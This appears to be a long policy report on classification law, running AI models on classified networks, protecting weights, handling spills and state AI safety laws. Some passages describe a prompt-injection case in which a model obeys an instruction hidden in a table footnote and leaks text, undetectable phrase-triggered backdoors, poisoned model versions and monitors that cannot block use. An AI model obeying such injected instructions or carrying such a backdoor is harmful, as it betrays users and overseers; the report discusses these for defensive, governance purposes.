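Whether a test is classified depends partly on who wrote it. A developer's own questions about hacking or virology are unclassified unless they draw on classified information, however dangerous the answers may be. But the White House's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, calls for a "classified benchmarking process" to measure the cyber skills of AI models. The questions used in that process could show an enemy which attacks the government fears most.

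A test score may be less sensitive than the test questions. "Passed 62 of 80" reveals little if outsiders don't know what the 80 tasks were, but a table of scores by type of attack might reveal a great deal. The June order tells agencies to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". Only cleared staff can receive a classified assessment, so the developer should ask for an unclassified version that the engineers who train the model can use.

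A document can be kept secret without being classified. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials met the August deadline for finishing a voluntary model-testing framework but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. A company that receives such a document should look for a formal classification marking and, if there is none, ask the sender whether the document is classified.

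Training code is usually unclassified because its methods are general and the company wrote it for its own use. The exceptions tend to be small files, such as a configuration file that lists the names of intelligence databases or a scoring rule that describes what a particular sensor can recognise.

Safety reports often mix classified and unclassified material. A public report on a commercial model raises no classification issue if the company did the tests itself. A report on a model in military use may describe how to make it fail, which falls under the order's category for system vulnerabilities. If the classified part is small, the order requires authors to put it in a separate annex whenever feasible. Safety staff without clearances can then read the rest of the report.

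### Discoveries a company makes alone

Discoveries in case C, which include the cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found in 2026, usually fail the ordinary test because they have no link to the government.

The Pentagon's classification manual follows this reading for independent research by contractors who had no access to related classified information. Officials may classify the results only if the government first acquires a proprietary interest in them, or if the contractor asks for classification while keeping ownership. Under NASA's similar *Proprietary information* rule, the agency has no power to classify a proposal that it declines to fund. If it would otherwise classify the proposal, it should explain to the company why protecting the information would be appropriate.

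A frontier developer is most vulnerable on the question of prior access to classified information. The July 2025 awards provide for classified briefings on threats. If a researcher attends a briefing on weaknesses in a cipher and later discovers a weakness herself, officials could argue that her discovery incorporates what they told her. The company would need records showing where the idea came from.

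Section 798 of title 18 of the United States Code makes it a crime to disclose classified information about the cryptographic systems of the United States or a foreign government. Under that section, information is classified if an agency has designated it for restricted distribution on national-security grounds, and the definition does not mention government ownership. Prosecutors could therefore try to use the section against a company that publishes a flaw in a cipher the government relies on. The company would argue that the agency had no power to make the designation, and would also have a strong First Amendment defence.

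### Nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act takes precedence over Executive Order 13526 on nuclear secrets. The act's category of Restricted Data covers information about nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes information the government has declassified. Because the category does not depend on who produced the information, the government holds that such information is secret from the moment it exists, an idea known as "born secret".

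The main test of that position is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a journalist without a clearance, worked out the principle of the hydrogen bomb from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his article and sent the Energy Department a draft to check. The government sued, and a federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication with a preliminary injunction. The judge accepted that much of the material was public but thought the article combined it in a way that could help a country build the bomb. While an appeal was pending, a local newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November.

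The appeal court never ruled, so only one trial judge has supported the "born secret" idea. The Energy Department has nonetheless applied its power to private work. In 2001, it classified parts of the Australian company Silex Systems' laser process for enriching uranium.

A language model can do much of what Morland did, and faster. If it assembles a workable warhead design from public physics, the answer may be Restricted Data even though every source was open. Anyone who communicates Restricted Data with reason to believe it will help a foreign nation can face up to ten years in prison, or up to life if they intended it to help. A company that knew its model gave such answers to foreign customers would be at serious legal risk.

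It is less clear whether the weights are Restricted Data. They may not contain a warhead design the way a blueprint does, but the model may be able to produce one on request. The company also cannot easily check such a design, because confirming that it would work may itself require Restricted Data. In 2025, Anthropic addressed part of this problem by working with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, to build a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations. A developer whose model gives a worrying answer should restrict access to the answer and call the Energy Department, and should not email it to colleagues to check it.

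### Patent secrecy and the First Amendment

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also applies to private work, but mainly through patent applications. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency concludes that publication would harm national security, the Commissioner for Patents must withhold the patent and order the applicant to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, and the Commissioner can renew it repeatedly. Applicants can claim compensation if they obey the order. Breaking it can lead to the loss of patent rights and up to two years in prison.

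The government has used the act against independent cryptographers. In 1978, it imposed orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee who had applied to patent a cipher device, and on the inventors of a voice scrambler in Seattle. It withdrew both after public protests.

The act has a large gap for AI findings, because the Commissioner cannot seal an invention if its developer never applies for a patent. Frontier developers can keep training methods as trade secrets, and a purely mathematical attack on a cipher may not be patentable. A developer that wants a patent should allow for a possible secrecy order before it announces the invention. It also needs a licence to file abroad within six months of its American application.

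The First Amendment makes it hard for the government to stop publication in advance. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971), the Supreme Court refused to block newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Progressive's case shows that a judge may decide differently when the subject is a hydrogen bomb. A research paper on a cryptographic flaw would probably get strong protection, at least if its authors had no access to classified information and hadn't signed a secrecy agreement.

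The case for First Amendment protection is weaker for weights than for papers. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. People rarely read weights for ideas, and mostly use them to run a model. A court could therefore protect a paper that describes a dangerous model while allowing the government more control over the model's weights.

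### Likely status in cases A, B and C

| Case | Object | Likely status | Reason | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Base weights | Unclassified | The company made them for its own market | The company, after checking any contract guidance |
| A | Prompts, answers and logs | As classified as their contents; at the network's highest level until reviewed | Users enter and generate classified information | Trained reviewers, using the guide |
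| A | Agency's test scores | Classified if they reveal a real weakness | The government produced them | The agency's classifying official |
| B | Training documents | As marked | Officials have already classified them | The agencies that wrote them |
| B | Adapted weights | Treat as classified at the data's highest level | They may reproduce classified facts | The agency's classifying official, preferably in the guide |
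| B | Training code | Mostly unclassified | The methods are general, but some files may name secret sources | The company's trained staff, using the guide |
| B | Safety report | Unclassified text with a classified annex | Only some findings reveal vulnerabilities | The company's trained staff, with the agency in doubtful cases |
| C | Company's own discovery | Usually unclassified | There is no government link | The company, unless officials can show prior access or an acquired interest |
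| C | Agency's assessment of the discovery | Classified if it meets the test | The government produced it | The agency's classifying official |
| C | Workable nuclear weapon design | Restricted Data, in the government's view | The Atomic Energy Act has no ownership condition | The Energy Department |
| C | Patent application | Unclassified, but open to a secrecy order | Publication could harm national security | The Commissioner for Patents, on a defence agency's advice |

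## Running a model on a classified network

A developer can send unclassified weights into a classified network fairly easily, but can take very little out. Officials must approve the room, the computers and the model before the model can run. Once it is running, the developer usually loses the live logs and remote access that it relies on to run a commercial service.

### Approving the room and the computers

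A company with a facility clearance still needs approval for the server room, normally from DCSA if the room is on the company's own premises. Because racks of servers cannot be locked in a safe each night, the room has to qualify for "open storage", which means its walls, doors and alarms protect the disks. If a room relies on alarms, federal rules require someone to respond within 30 minutes when it holds Secret material. For Top Secret, the limit is 15 minutes, or five if the surrounding site offers too little protection. Sensitive compartmented information needs a special facility, known as a SCIF, which an intelligence agency inspects against stricter standards, including standards for sound and stray electronic signals.

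The computers need separate approval. The Pentagon assigns each cloud service an impact level based on the information it may hold. Levels 1 and 3 no longer exist.

| Level | What the service may hold |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and low-risk unclassified information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
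| "7" | The most highly classified information; the label is only semi-official |

The intelligence agencies instead give each system three separate ratings of low, moderate or high, for the harm that would follow if its information leaked, if someone altered it, or if it became unavailable. These ratings determine which protections the system needs. Agencies are supposed to accept each other's test results where they can, but each decides whether to accept the risk on its own network.

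After a cloud service passes at level 6, the Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Pentagon's computing, gives it a provisional authorisation. The customer's authorising official must then sign an authority to operate for the system built on it before that system can be used. If a contractor owns the system, its security manager writes a security plan and DCSA gives the authorisation, usually for up to three years. The Pentagon announced a faster successor to this process in September 2025, so a developer should ask which version its customer follows.

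Announcements often do not distinguish between these stages. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that in May the Pentagon approved AI from Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection and SpaceX for levels 6 and 7. Some of the eight were still finalising their contracts, and the Pentagon did not say when any model would be available.

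### Moving the weights

The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes and fit on a portable drive. The transfer usually goes roughly like this:

1. The developer fixes the exact version and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. It sends the hash separately from the weights.
2. The developer copies the weights to a new encrypted drive, or the host downloads them to an unclassified machine.
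3. The host compares the hash and scans the files for malicious software. Some older formats for weights can run hidden code when someone opens them, so a format that stores only numbers is safer.
4. A trained transfer officer moves the files to the classified side, by drive or through a one-way link, and records the transfer.
5. Any drive that a classified machine could have written to stays inside.

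These checks can show that the right file arrived and contains no ordinary malware. Nobody can yet reliably tell from a model's weights whether someone trained it to misbehave in response to a certain phrase, so the checks can't rule that out.

OpenAI used the physical route at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In May 2025 its representatives arrived with armed security and locked metal briefcases holding the weights of its o3 model, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*. They came to install the model on Venado, a supercomputer with about 3,480 Nvidia chips and no internet connection.

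### Who holds the weights

A developer can own the weights and still have no physical control over the copy in use.

| Host | Who has the disks | Who can stop or replace the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The provider's cleared staff, in a data centre reserved for government work | The provider, on the customer's instructions; the developer only if the contract gives it a role |
| Prime contractor | The contractor, or a cloud provider it rents from | The contractor, on the customer's instructions |
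| Agency | The agency, or the contractor that runs its laboratory | The agency |

Two companies may host a model at once. When Palantir began offering Claude to defence customers in November 2024, it managed the software, but its Secret-level environment ran on Amazon's cloud, on disks in Amazon's data centres. A developer should find out which company holds the disks and which holds the encryption keys, and get a written record of every copy of the model, including backups.

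### Testing and permission to operate

The best public account of testing comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before approving it for operational use. They give it prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people and with a baseline for the model. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests, and only responds to feedback and requests. Most of this comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector work, but the government did not rebut it and relied on the same account of the testing in its argument.

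A senior official first argued that Anthropic might sabotage an operation by altering Claude or switching it off partway through. Later in the case, the government said its real concern was a "poisoned" new version. That risk is more plausible, because the developer produces each new version and testers can try only a small fraction of possible prompts. But, as the judge pointed out, it applies to any supplier of a model that nobody can fully inspect.

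Approval tends to take much longer than installation. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, a person close to Palantir said that swapping one model for another was simple. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official at Georgetown University, said in the same article that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon "takes months and months and months".

### What changes once the model is inside

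Logs stay on the network because they may contain classified prompts and answers, so even small faults take a lot of work to fix. Suppose analysts notice that the model confuses dates in long diplomatic cables. On a commercial service, an engineer with permission to see the log would rerun the request. On a classified network, a cleared engineer has to reproduce the fault there, describe it without using anything classified, and have a trained reviewer release the description. Uncleared colleagues then write a similar prompt, work on the fault, and send the fix back through transfer and testing. They may never see a fault that appears only with the real cables.

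Developers also lose outside monitoring on a classified network. On a commercial service, a developer can notice an account that tries hundreds of phrasings to get round a refusal. Claude Gov, Anthropic's version for national security users, has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but US District Court for the Northern District of California records show that Anthropic cannot see the scores and that the monitor cannot block anything. In an appeal filing covered by Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), the company said that it had no "kill switch" either. The July 2025 awards require developers to forecast the risks of their future models, but a developer that cannot monitor use has little evidence of how the military uses its current ones.

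Updates arrive late because the developer of a model like Claude trains a new model instead of issuing small patches, and the host then has to replace the old one. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) reported the Los Alamos deal on 30 January. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August that o3 was running on Venado's classified network, seven months after the deal and about three weeks after OpenAI had released GPT-5 to the public. The first installation on a new machine is probably slower than later ones, so this single case does not show that the Pentagon's 30-day target for new models is impossible.

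One advantage of a fixed model is that the customer uses the same version it tested. In its March 2026 memorandum on Anthropic, the Pentagon warned that Claude might "drift" as the company introduced new data. But according to undisputed evidence in court, a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own.

### Safeguards a developer keeps and loses

A model's learned habits of refusing or warning are stored in its weights, so it keeps them on a classified network unless someone retrains it. Filters are not part of the weights, so the developer has to get them installed and approved on the network separately. Anthropic and OpenAI have quite different arrangements.

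| Safeguard | Claude Gov, early 2026 | OpenAI's Pentagon agreement, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Kept, in a model adapted for national security users | Kept |
| Filters | A monitor that records risk scores and cannot intervene | Classifiers that OpenAI runs and updates |
| Developer's view of use | None | OpenAI says it can verify its red lines independently |
| Developer's staff | Respond to feedback and requests | Cleared engineers, with cleared safety researchers "in the loop" |
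| Usage limits | Contract only | Contract, backed by the filters and staff |
| Remote shutdown | None | Not published |

OpenAI argued that other labs had reduced their guardrails for national security work and relied mainly on usage policies. The court evidence largely supports this claim about Anthropic, which had no technical means of enforcing its policy. The evidence about OpenAI's own arrangement is weaker because it is mostly the company's own description, and the government has redacted the contract's oversight section.

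Independent verification is also difficult. A classifier can detect a request to rank a list of coordinates, but it may not be able to distinguish an exercise from an air strike. Its alerts may be classified, in which case a cleared researcher who sees one can't discuss it with uncleared colleagues, who may include the head of safety. The developer should therefore agree in advance who may read the alerts and how a serious one will reach someone at the company with the authority to act.

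A developer can also leave the wrong safeguards in place. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the standard commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the CDC and its suppliers to make the model suitable for public health work. On a classified network, Anthropic might have learned of the refusals only if a user was allowed to describe them.

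### Documented deployments

The best-documented uses are at the national laboratories. In May 2024 Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory in Albuquerque, gave its staff a chat tool, which Sandia National Laboratories (2025) described as being for sensitive unclassified questions. The Venado supercomputer runs a model for classified work. Weapons researchers at Los Alamos, Sandia and Lawrence Livermore use it from their desktop computers, much like a public chatbot. Vox reports that Los Alamos now uses AI with data from the more than 1,000 nuclear tests the United States carried out before it stopped in 1992, to study whether ageing weapons would still work.

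The move to a secure network also cut off several unclassified research projects that had been using Venado. This was a major reason for the laboratory's plan to buy two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less sensitive science.

Defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic lists intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses. In March 2026, Kahn described a more limited role, saying that Claude sat on top of existing software in certain parts of the network, worked more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The two descriptions are compatible, because a chatbot that summarises reports can still influence an operational plan.

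According to Scientific American, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be on the Pentagon's classified networks until early 2026. That claim covers only the Pentagon, as o3 was already running at the Energy Department's Los Alamos laboratory. By September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work from Claude to other models.

### Performance and delay

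The most quoted comparison comes from an unnamed US official in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an article in the trade publication DefenseScoop. The official pays for Claude at home and reported doing in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. This is one person's estimate, and it concerns GenAI.mil, a military platform for unclassified work. The official blamed missing features more than poor models. GenAI.mil had no programming interface, so the official could not build agents on it, and it did not work inside their inbox.

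Classified networks probably have the same problem to some degree, because each connection between a model and another system needs approval. The size of the loss is unknown, and measuring it would require timed tests of the same model on the same tasks inside and outside a classified network. Other accounts are more favourable. Another official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before presenting it. At Los Alamos, the head of high-performance computing was surprised by "how fast people became dependent" on o3. These remarks show demand, which is weaker evidence than a measured gain in speed or accuracy.

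Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said that military users of Maven preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He led the negotiations that broke down with Anthropic, so he is not a neutral judge. His argument for having several suppliers is stronger, since a customer with one approved model has no alternative if that model falls behind. But every additional model needs testing, and its users have to learn its weaknesses. Kahn worries that people accustomed to Claude will keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement makes different ones.

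A developer's first deployment also has to wait for its facility clearance. DCSA took 18 months to vet Anthropic for a Top Secret one.

### Protecting the weights from theft

Model weights are hard to steal from a classified network, because it has no internet connection and only cleared people can get near the machines. In case A, however, the same or very similar weights are also stored in commercial data centres, and a spy would try the least secure of these sites. Guarding the government's copy does little to protect the other copies. The adapted weights in case B are safer, because they should exist only on approved systems.

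In 2024 RAND, a research organisation, published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights. The first should stop amateurs, and the fifth should stop the most capable states even when they make the theft a top priority. The scale does not require anyone to adopt these protections. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) considered how to get such standards adopted in another RAND study, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They interviewed experts and examined seven security regimes in American industries, including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, then proposed three models for enforcing standards and a fourth, voluntary approach.

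| Approach | Who would run it | Checks and penalties | Security, in RAND's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, created by Congress | Inspections and government hacking tests; fines or suspension of operations | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | GSA, through an extension of its cloud approval programme | Outside audits; loss of authorisation | Medium |
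| Industry certification | A consortium of companies | Outside audits; public loss of certification | Medium-low |
| Voluntary cooperation | Companies, with government help | None in common | Low |

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements. Authorisation for federal use is closest to the present system, and a developer that wants classified work would have a strong reason to take part. But a company could leave by giving up government sales, and strict rules would encourage that. Government-enforced standards would cover every high-risk developer but would cost industry the most. They suit the problem of stolen weights best, because thieves may target a developer whether or not it has a federal contract. The case for them is weaker if one doubts that a stolen model could do catastrophic harm, and Mitch and colleagues base the choice largely on that question.

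For now, a developer has to combine its contract terms with its own standards. The basic measures are to keep few copies of the weights, encrypt them, require two people to approve any export of them, and limit how quickly data can leave the servers. The limit works because the weights are much larger than ordinary answers. If a server can send out only 10 gigabytes a day, copying 2 terabytes of weights would take 200 days.

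### When classified data spills

A spill occurs when classified information gets onto a system not approved for it. For example, an analyst might paste a Secret paragraph into GenAI.mil, or an engineer might attach a classified error report to an ordinary support ticket. Software can search for markings such as "SECRET//NOFORN", but it will miss a fact someone typed from memory. Companies often depend on the person who made the mistake to report it, so punishing every honest error is likely to make spills harder to detect.

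The first task is to stop the information spreading. Staff should isolate the affected machines and accounts, pause backups and automatic copying, and list everyone who may have seen the material. They should not forward the document to show colleagues what happened. They should not delete anything until the security officer tells them to, because investigators need to know where the material went.

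The industrial security rule requires the company to begin a preliminary inquiry immediately. If the inquiry confirms a loss or compromise, or cannot rule one out, the company reports it to DCSA. DCSA's guidance calls for a first report within 24 hours for Top Secret and 72 hours for lower levels. The report must be sent over a secure channel if it contains any of the spilled details. The company also tells its government customer, which contacts the agency that owns the information. That agency assesses the damage and decides how thoroughly the company must clean its systems.

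Removing even one classified file from shared hardware can be expensive. Overwriting a solid-state drive may miss spare memory cells, so the government may insist on destroying the drive. If the data was encrypted with its own key, the agency may accept destroying the key instead. Suppose a Secret file reaches a training cluster of 1,000 servers, each with eight AI chips, and the company has to shut the cluster down for three days. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the idle time alone costs about $1.7 million (8,000 × 72 × $3). A company can reduce its costs by giving each project its own storage and encryption keys, and by specifying in the contract who pays when a government user causes a spill.

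If a company has already trained a model on a classified file, the weights may contain part of it. The company can retrain from the last version saved before the file was added, provided it kept that version and knows when that happened. If customers are already using the model, the company should consult the agency that owns the information before withdrawing the model, because a sudden recall could lead a foreign intelligence service to search the model for the information.

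## Separating classified from open work inside one company

A developer that does both classified and open work has to keep classified information out of its commercial products without cutting the classified project off from its best engineers. The Code of Federal Regulations mostly lets the company decide how to do this. It requires written procedures only where the overseeing agency considers them necessary to prevent a loss of classified information, and it sets no minimum separation between a classified project and a commercial one.

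### Teams, buildings, code and computing

Companies usually do classified and open work in separate workplaces. They move commercial models, code and research into the classified side, but nothing comes out without a review.

Putting the classified team in its own building is partly a matter of convenience, because it gives government inspectors less reason to search the commercial offices. They may still examine "all areas and receptacles" under the contractor's control.

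The classified team takes a fixed copy of the commercial code and keeps its changes in its own repository. The two copies then diverge, and a bug fixed in one can remain in the other. The team can limit this by putting its additions in separate modules and leaving the shared code unchanged. It then gets fixes to the shared code with the next commercial copy.

Running classified work on separate computers wastes capacity, because the company cannot use a classified cluster's idle chips for commercial work. A cluster in use 40 per cent of the time costs two and a half times as much per useful hour as one in constant use.

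Engineers who work full-time on classified projects are the easiest to keep separate from open work, but they fall behind on commercial methods. Those who split their week between the two stay current but have more chances to accidentally disclose classified information. Assignments of about a year are a reasonable compromise, if the engineer then spends some time away from the commercial work closest to the classified project.

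### Reviewing what comes back

The company's reviewer can use the classification guide to decide that an item contains nothing classified, but cannot declassify anything. If the guide does not cover the item, the reviewer has to ask the government customer.

An item's form matters as much as its subject in deciding whether it can move from classified to open work. A reviewer can check a 40-word description of a fault in minutes, but nobody can read a file of adapted weights or check 100,000 model answers for classified information. A sensible company therefore lets only short written descriptions and small pieces of code return to the open side.

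For each item, the reviewer should ask:

1. Does it state or imply a fact that the guide classifies, alone or combined with what the company has already published?
2. Does it show who uses the model, or for what?
3. Could the commercial team have found it through its own testing?
4. Does the contract let the company use it?

If the answer to the first question is yes, a yes to the third does not change that. An agency can classify a fact that outsiders could have guessed, and an engineer who confirms the guess may disclose something new.

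### What a cleared engineer may reuse

People carry most knowledge out of classified work in their heads, so there is no document to review. The Pentagon agreements that The Intercept obtained make this likely because they combine classified briefings with work on improving frontier models.

Trade secret law usually lets employees take their general skill and experience to a new job, but secrecy law has no such exception. Some commercial agreements contain a "residuals" clause, which lets staff use whatever they remember without notes. A government contract could include a residuals clause for unclassified information, but the clause could not let an engineer use a classified fact just because she remembered it.

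The line between skill and secret is clearer in some cases than in others:

| Lesson from the classified project | Use on the commercial model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The model confuses dates in very long documents | Yes, after review | Ordinary testing could reveal it |
| A certain setting makes fine-tuning more stable | Usually, if the contract allows | It concerns a method, not the data |
| The model mistranslates one regional dialect | Only with the agency's approval | The dialect may show whom the agency listens to |
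| A sensor produces a recognisable pattern of errors | No | It describes a military capability |
| The adapted model's answers make good training examples | No | They may contain classified facts |

Steering is harder to police than any of these. Suppose the engineer returns to the commercial team and suggests testing the model on that dialect. She has revealed no document and perhaps broken no explicit instruction, but her colleagues may wonder why she chose it.

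One test is whether she could justify the suggestion to an uncleared colleague using only public sources and the company's own unclassified experiments. Hindsight weakens this test, because an idea often looks obvious to someone who already knows it works. The company can make the test more reliable by keeping a dated list of the faults it knew about and the experiments it had planned before her assignment. If the dialect was on the list, the commercial team can test it as planned. If not, she should take the idea to the reviewer before mentioning it to anyone else.

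### A fault shared with the public product

Suppose an intelligence agency runs a developer's commercial model on a Secret network. Analysts give the model a captured file. It follows an instruction hidden in a table footnote and copies text from other documents into its answer. A cleared engineer suspects that the public product has the same fault because it uses the same weights.

The engineer reports this within the classified project. The capture of the file, the agency's interest in it and the exact wording of the attack may all be classified, but the general weakness may be unclassified. She therefore drafts one sentence that covers only the weakness: "Test whether the model obeys instructions in table footnotes." The company's reviewer checks the sentence against the guide, and the agency approves it in writing.

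Uncleared testers then write their own files and try them on the public product. If they reproduce the fault, the company has an unclassified record of it and can fix the product normally. The process resembles the "clean room" method Phoenix Technologies used in the 1980s to make software compatible with IBM's personal computer. One group studied IBM's code and wrote a specification, and programmers who had never seen the code worked from it.

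Once the public fix appears, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the model and work out what changed. Approving the new model for the classified network may take months, so the agency needs a temporary protection there, such as stripping out footnotes, before the public fix is released.

Delay also puts customers at risk. If they process 10 million documents a day and one in a million contains such an attack, a 60-day government review exposes them to about 600 more attacks.

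The agency might refuse to release the sentence, to protect its source or because it wants to use the weakness against others. The company can challenge the classification but cannot tell its testers about the weakness in the meantime. Suddenly ordering a test of footnotes would come close to telling them. A routine programme that already tests every part of a document is safer, because it may find the weakness without a hint. The company should also stop making any public claim that the weakness makes untrue.

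### What separation cost in aerospace

The CFM56 jet engine is an example of separation that worked. In the early 1970s General Electric (GE) wanted to build this airliner engine with the French company Snecma. Its core came from the engine of the B-1 bomber, and in 1972 the US government refused to let GE export it. A settlement the following year let GE build the core in the United States and ship it to France as a sealed unit, and provided for about $80 million in royalties to the government. Snecma could attach its parts without studying the core, much as a developer can keep a classified adapter separate from its base weights. The CFM56 became one of the best-selling jet engines in history.

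Satellite makers had more trouble controlling knowledge. In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after lift-off. Insurers wanted outside experts to check China's explanation, so Loral led a review that included engineers from Hughes, another satellite maker. The review's findings reached China without the necessary US licence. Loral agreed to pay $20 million in 2002. In 2003 Hughes and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, agreed to pay $32 million over this and earlier cases. The engineers were explaining why something had gone wrong, which can teach the listener more than a blueprint. The dispute was mainly about export-controlled information, not classified information, but an AI company could make the same mistake.

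Nobody has a good figure for the cost of secrecy alone. A 1994 study for the Pentagon by the consultancies Coopers & Lybrand and TASC estimated that the department's rules added about 18 per cent to contractors' costs at ten sites. That figure includes the cost of accounting and quality rules, so it is more useful for explaining why companies separated their military and commercial plants than for estimating the cost of guarding secrets.

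### Oversight by people without clearances

Uncleared directors, safety researchers and lawyers cannot see classified prompts, logs, test results or safety annexes. A general counsel may therefore know the contract's limits on surveillance but be unable to check whether a particular use breaks them. A safety researcher may not know that an official has asked for something like the "minimal refusal rates" in the Pentagon document that Biddle found.

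Access to safety measures may also be restricted. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the administration was working with AI companies on secret safety measures. Lawmakers criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

The industrial security rule requires the senior management official to stay fully informed about the company's classified operations. It also requires the yearly self-inspection certificate to confirm that the other key managers have been briefed on the inspection. That briefing covers whether the company protects classified information properly, but it need not cover whether the model is reliable or whether the government is using it within the agreed limits.

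Formally excluding directors from classified work also makes it harder for them to fulfill their duty to oversee serious risks. In 2021 a Delaware court let shareholders sue Boeing's directors over the 737 MAX crashes, partly because the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety. A board that excludes all its independent members from classified work may struggle to show that it oversees that work at all. The rule also lets a board exclude a director only from Top Secret information, so that she remains eligible for Secret.

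A company has three main ways to fill the gap:

| Remedy | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared board committee | It can have the authority to stop a project | Directors may lack technical knowledge, and each still needs a need to know |
| Cleared safety reviewers | They can understand the logs and tests | Managers may overrule them, and the government can withdraw their clearances |
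| Unclassified summaries | The whole board and safety team can read them | The people who run the project choose what goes in, and the agency may edit them |

The committee is the most important of these because the other two only supply information. It works best if the full board agrees in advance that the committee can suspend work without disclosing its classified reasons. Cleared reviewers should report to it directly. Retired officials are the quickest to appoint, since many still hold clearances. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, on its board in 2024. But a committee made up only of the customer's former leaders would be a weak check on the customer.

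Summaries are more useful if they cover a fixed set of questions. The contract could let the company tell its board each quarter how many serious alerts it received, whether anyone asked it to weaken a safeguard, and whether use stayed within the agreed categories. The board could then treat a refusal to answer any of these questions as a warning.

### State safety laws

Large frontier developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents under the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. New York's governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The Illinois act was signed on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's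 *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties from 2028 |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| National-security redactions | Published documents | Published documents | Published documents |
| Exemption for a conflicting federal contract | Yes, for a strict conflict | None | None in the provisions on frameworks, audits and incidents |
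| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |

An earlier Senate version of the Illinois General Assembly's bill had no federal-contract exemption among its main provisions either.

All three laws exclude risks from "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definition of catastrophic risk. This exclusion is narrower than an exemption for military models, because the framework must still cover all the developer's frontier models. The laws define these as models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any fine-tuning. A developer must also publish a transparency report when it gives a third party a new or substantially modified frontier model, unless the main purpose is development or evaluation. Delivering an adapted model to an agency (case B) appears to qualify. The developer can redact the report, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as secrecy permits.

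The exclusion also does not apply to every reportable incident. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it results in death or injury. Neither definition mentions catastrophic risk, so if a military model escaped control and killed someone, the incident would seem reportable even if the operation was lawful.

Companies may redact the documents they publish, but that permission does not cover incident reports. A state still cannot authorise anyone to disclose classified information that federal law protects, though the position is less clear for sensitive but unclassified government material. The laws require little more than the date, a short description and the reason the event qualifies, so a company can often write an unclassified report. If the date would reveal an operation, the company should send what it can, explain that federal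 law prevents it from giving the rest, and amend the report later.

The 72-hour deadline is the harder problem. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours can start once the developer has enough information to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Courts often treat what employees learn at work as the company's knowledge, so the time may run from when a cleared engineer finds out, even if nobody in the uncleared legal department knows. The contract should require the agency to review a draft report within, say, 48 hours.

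A secure federal reporting system could solve part of this, because all three laws let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard once the state has designated one. New York would still require copies of the federal reports, so the secrecy problem would remain there. Illinois requires that the federal standard include independent audits.

Illinois auditors are entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for their work, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes. The company can require them to read the material on its premises and take no notes. Those precautions do not give an auditor a clearance or a need to know, so the auditor will not be able to see some classified material. The company could hire a cleared audit firm and ask the agency to approve access. Otherwise, the auditor's report should state which deployments the auditor did not examine.

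The three laws also prohibit materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and penalise a large developer that breaks its own framework. A company that cannot see how the military uses its model would risk a penalty if its framework promised to monitor every deployment. The fine can reach $1 million in California, and $3 million for a repeat violation in New York.

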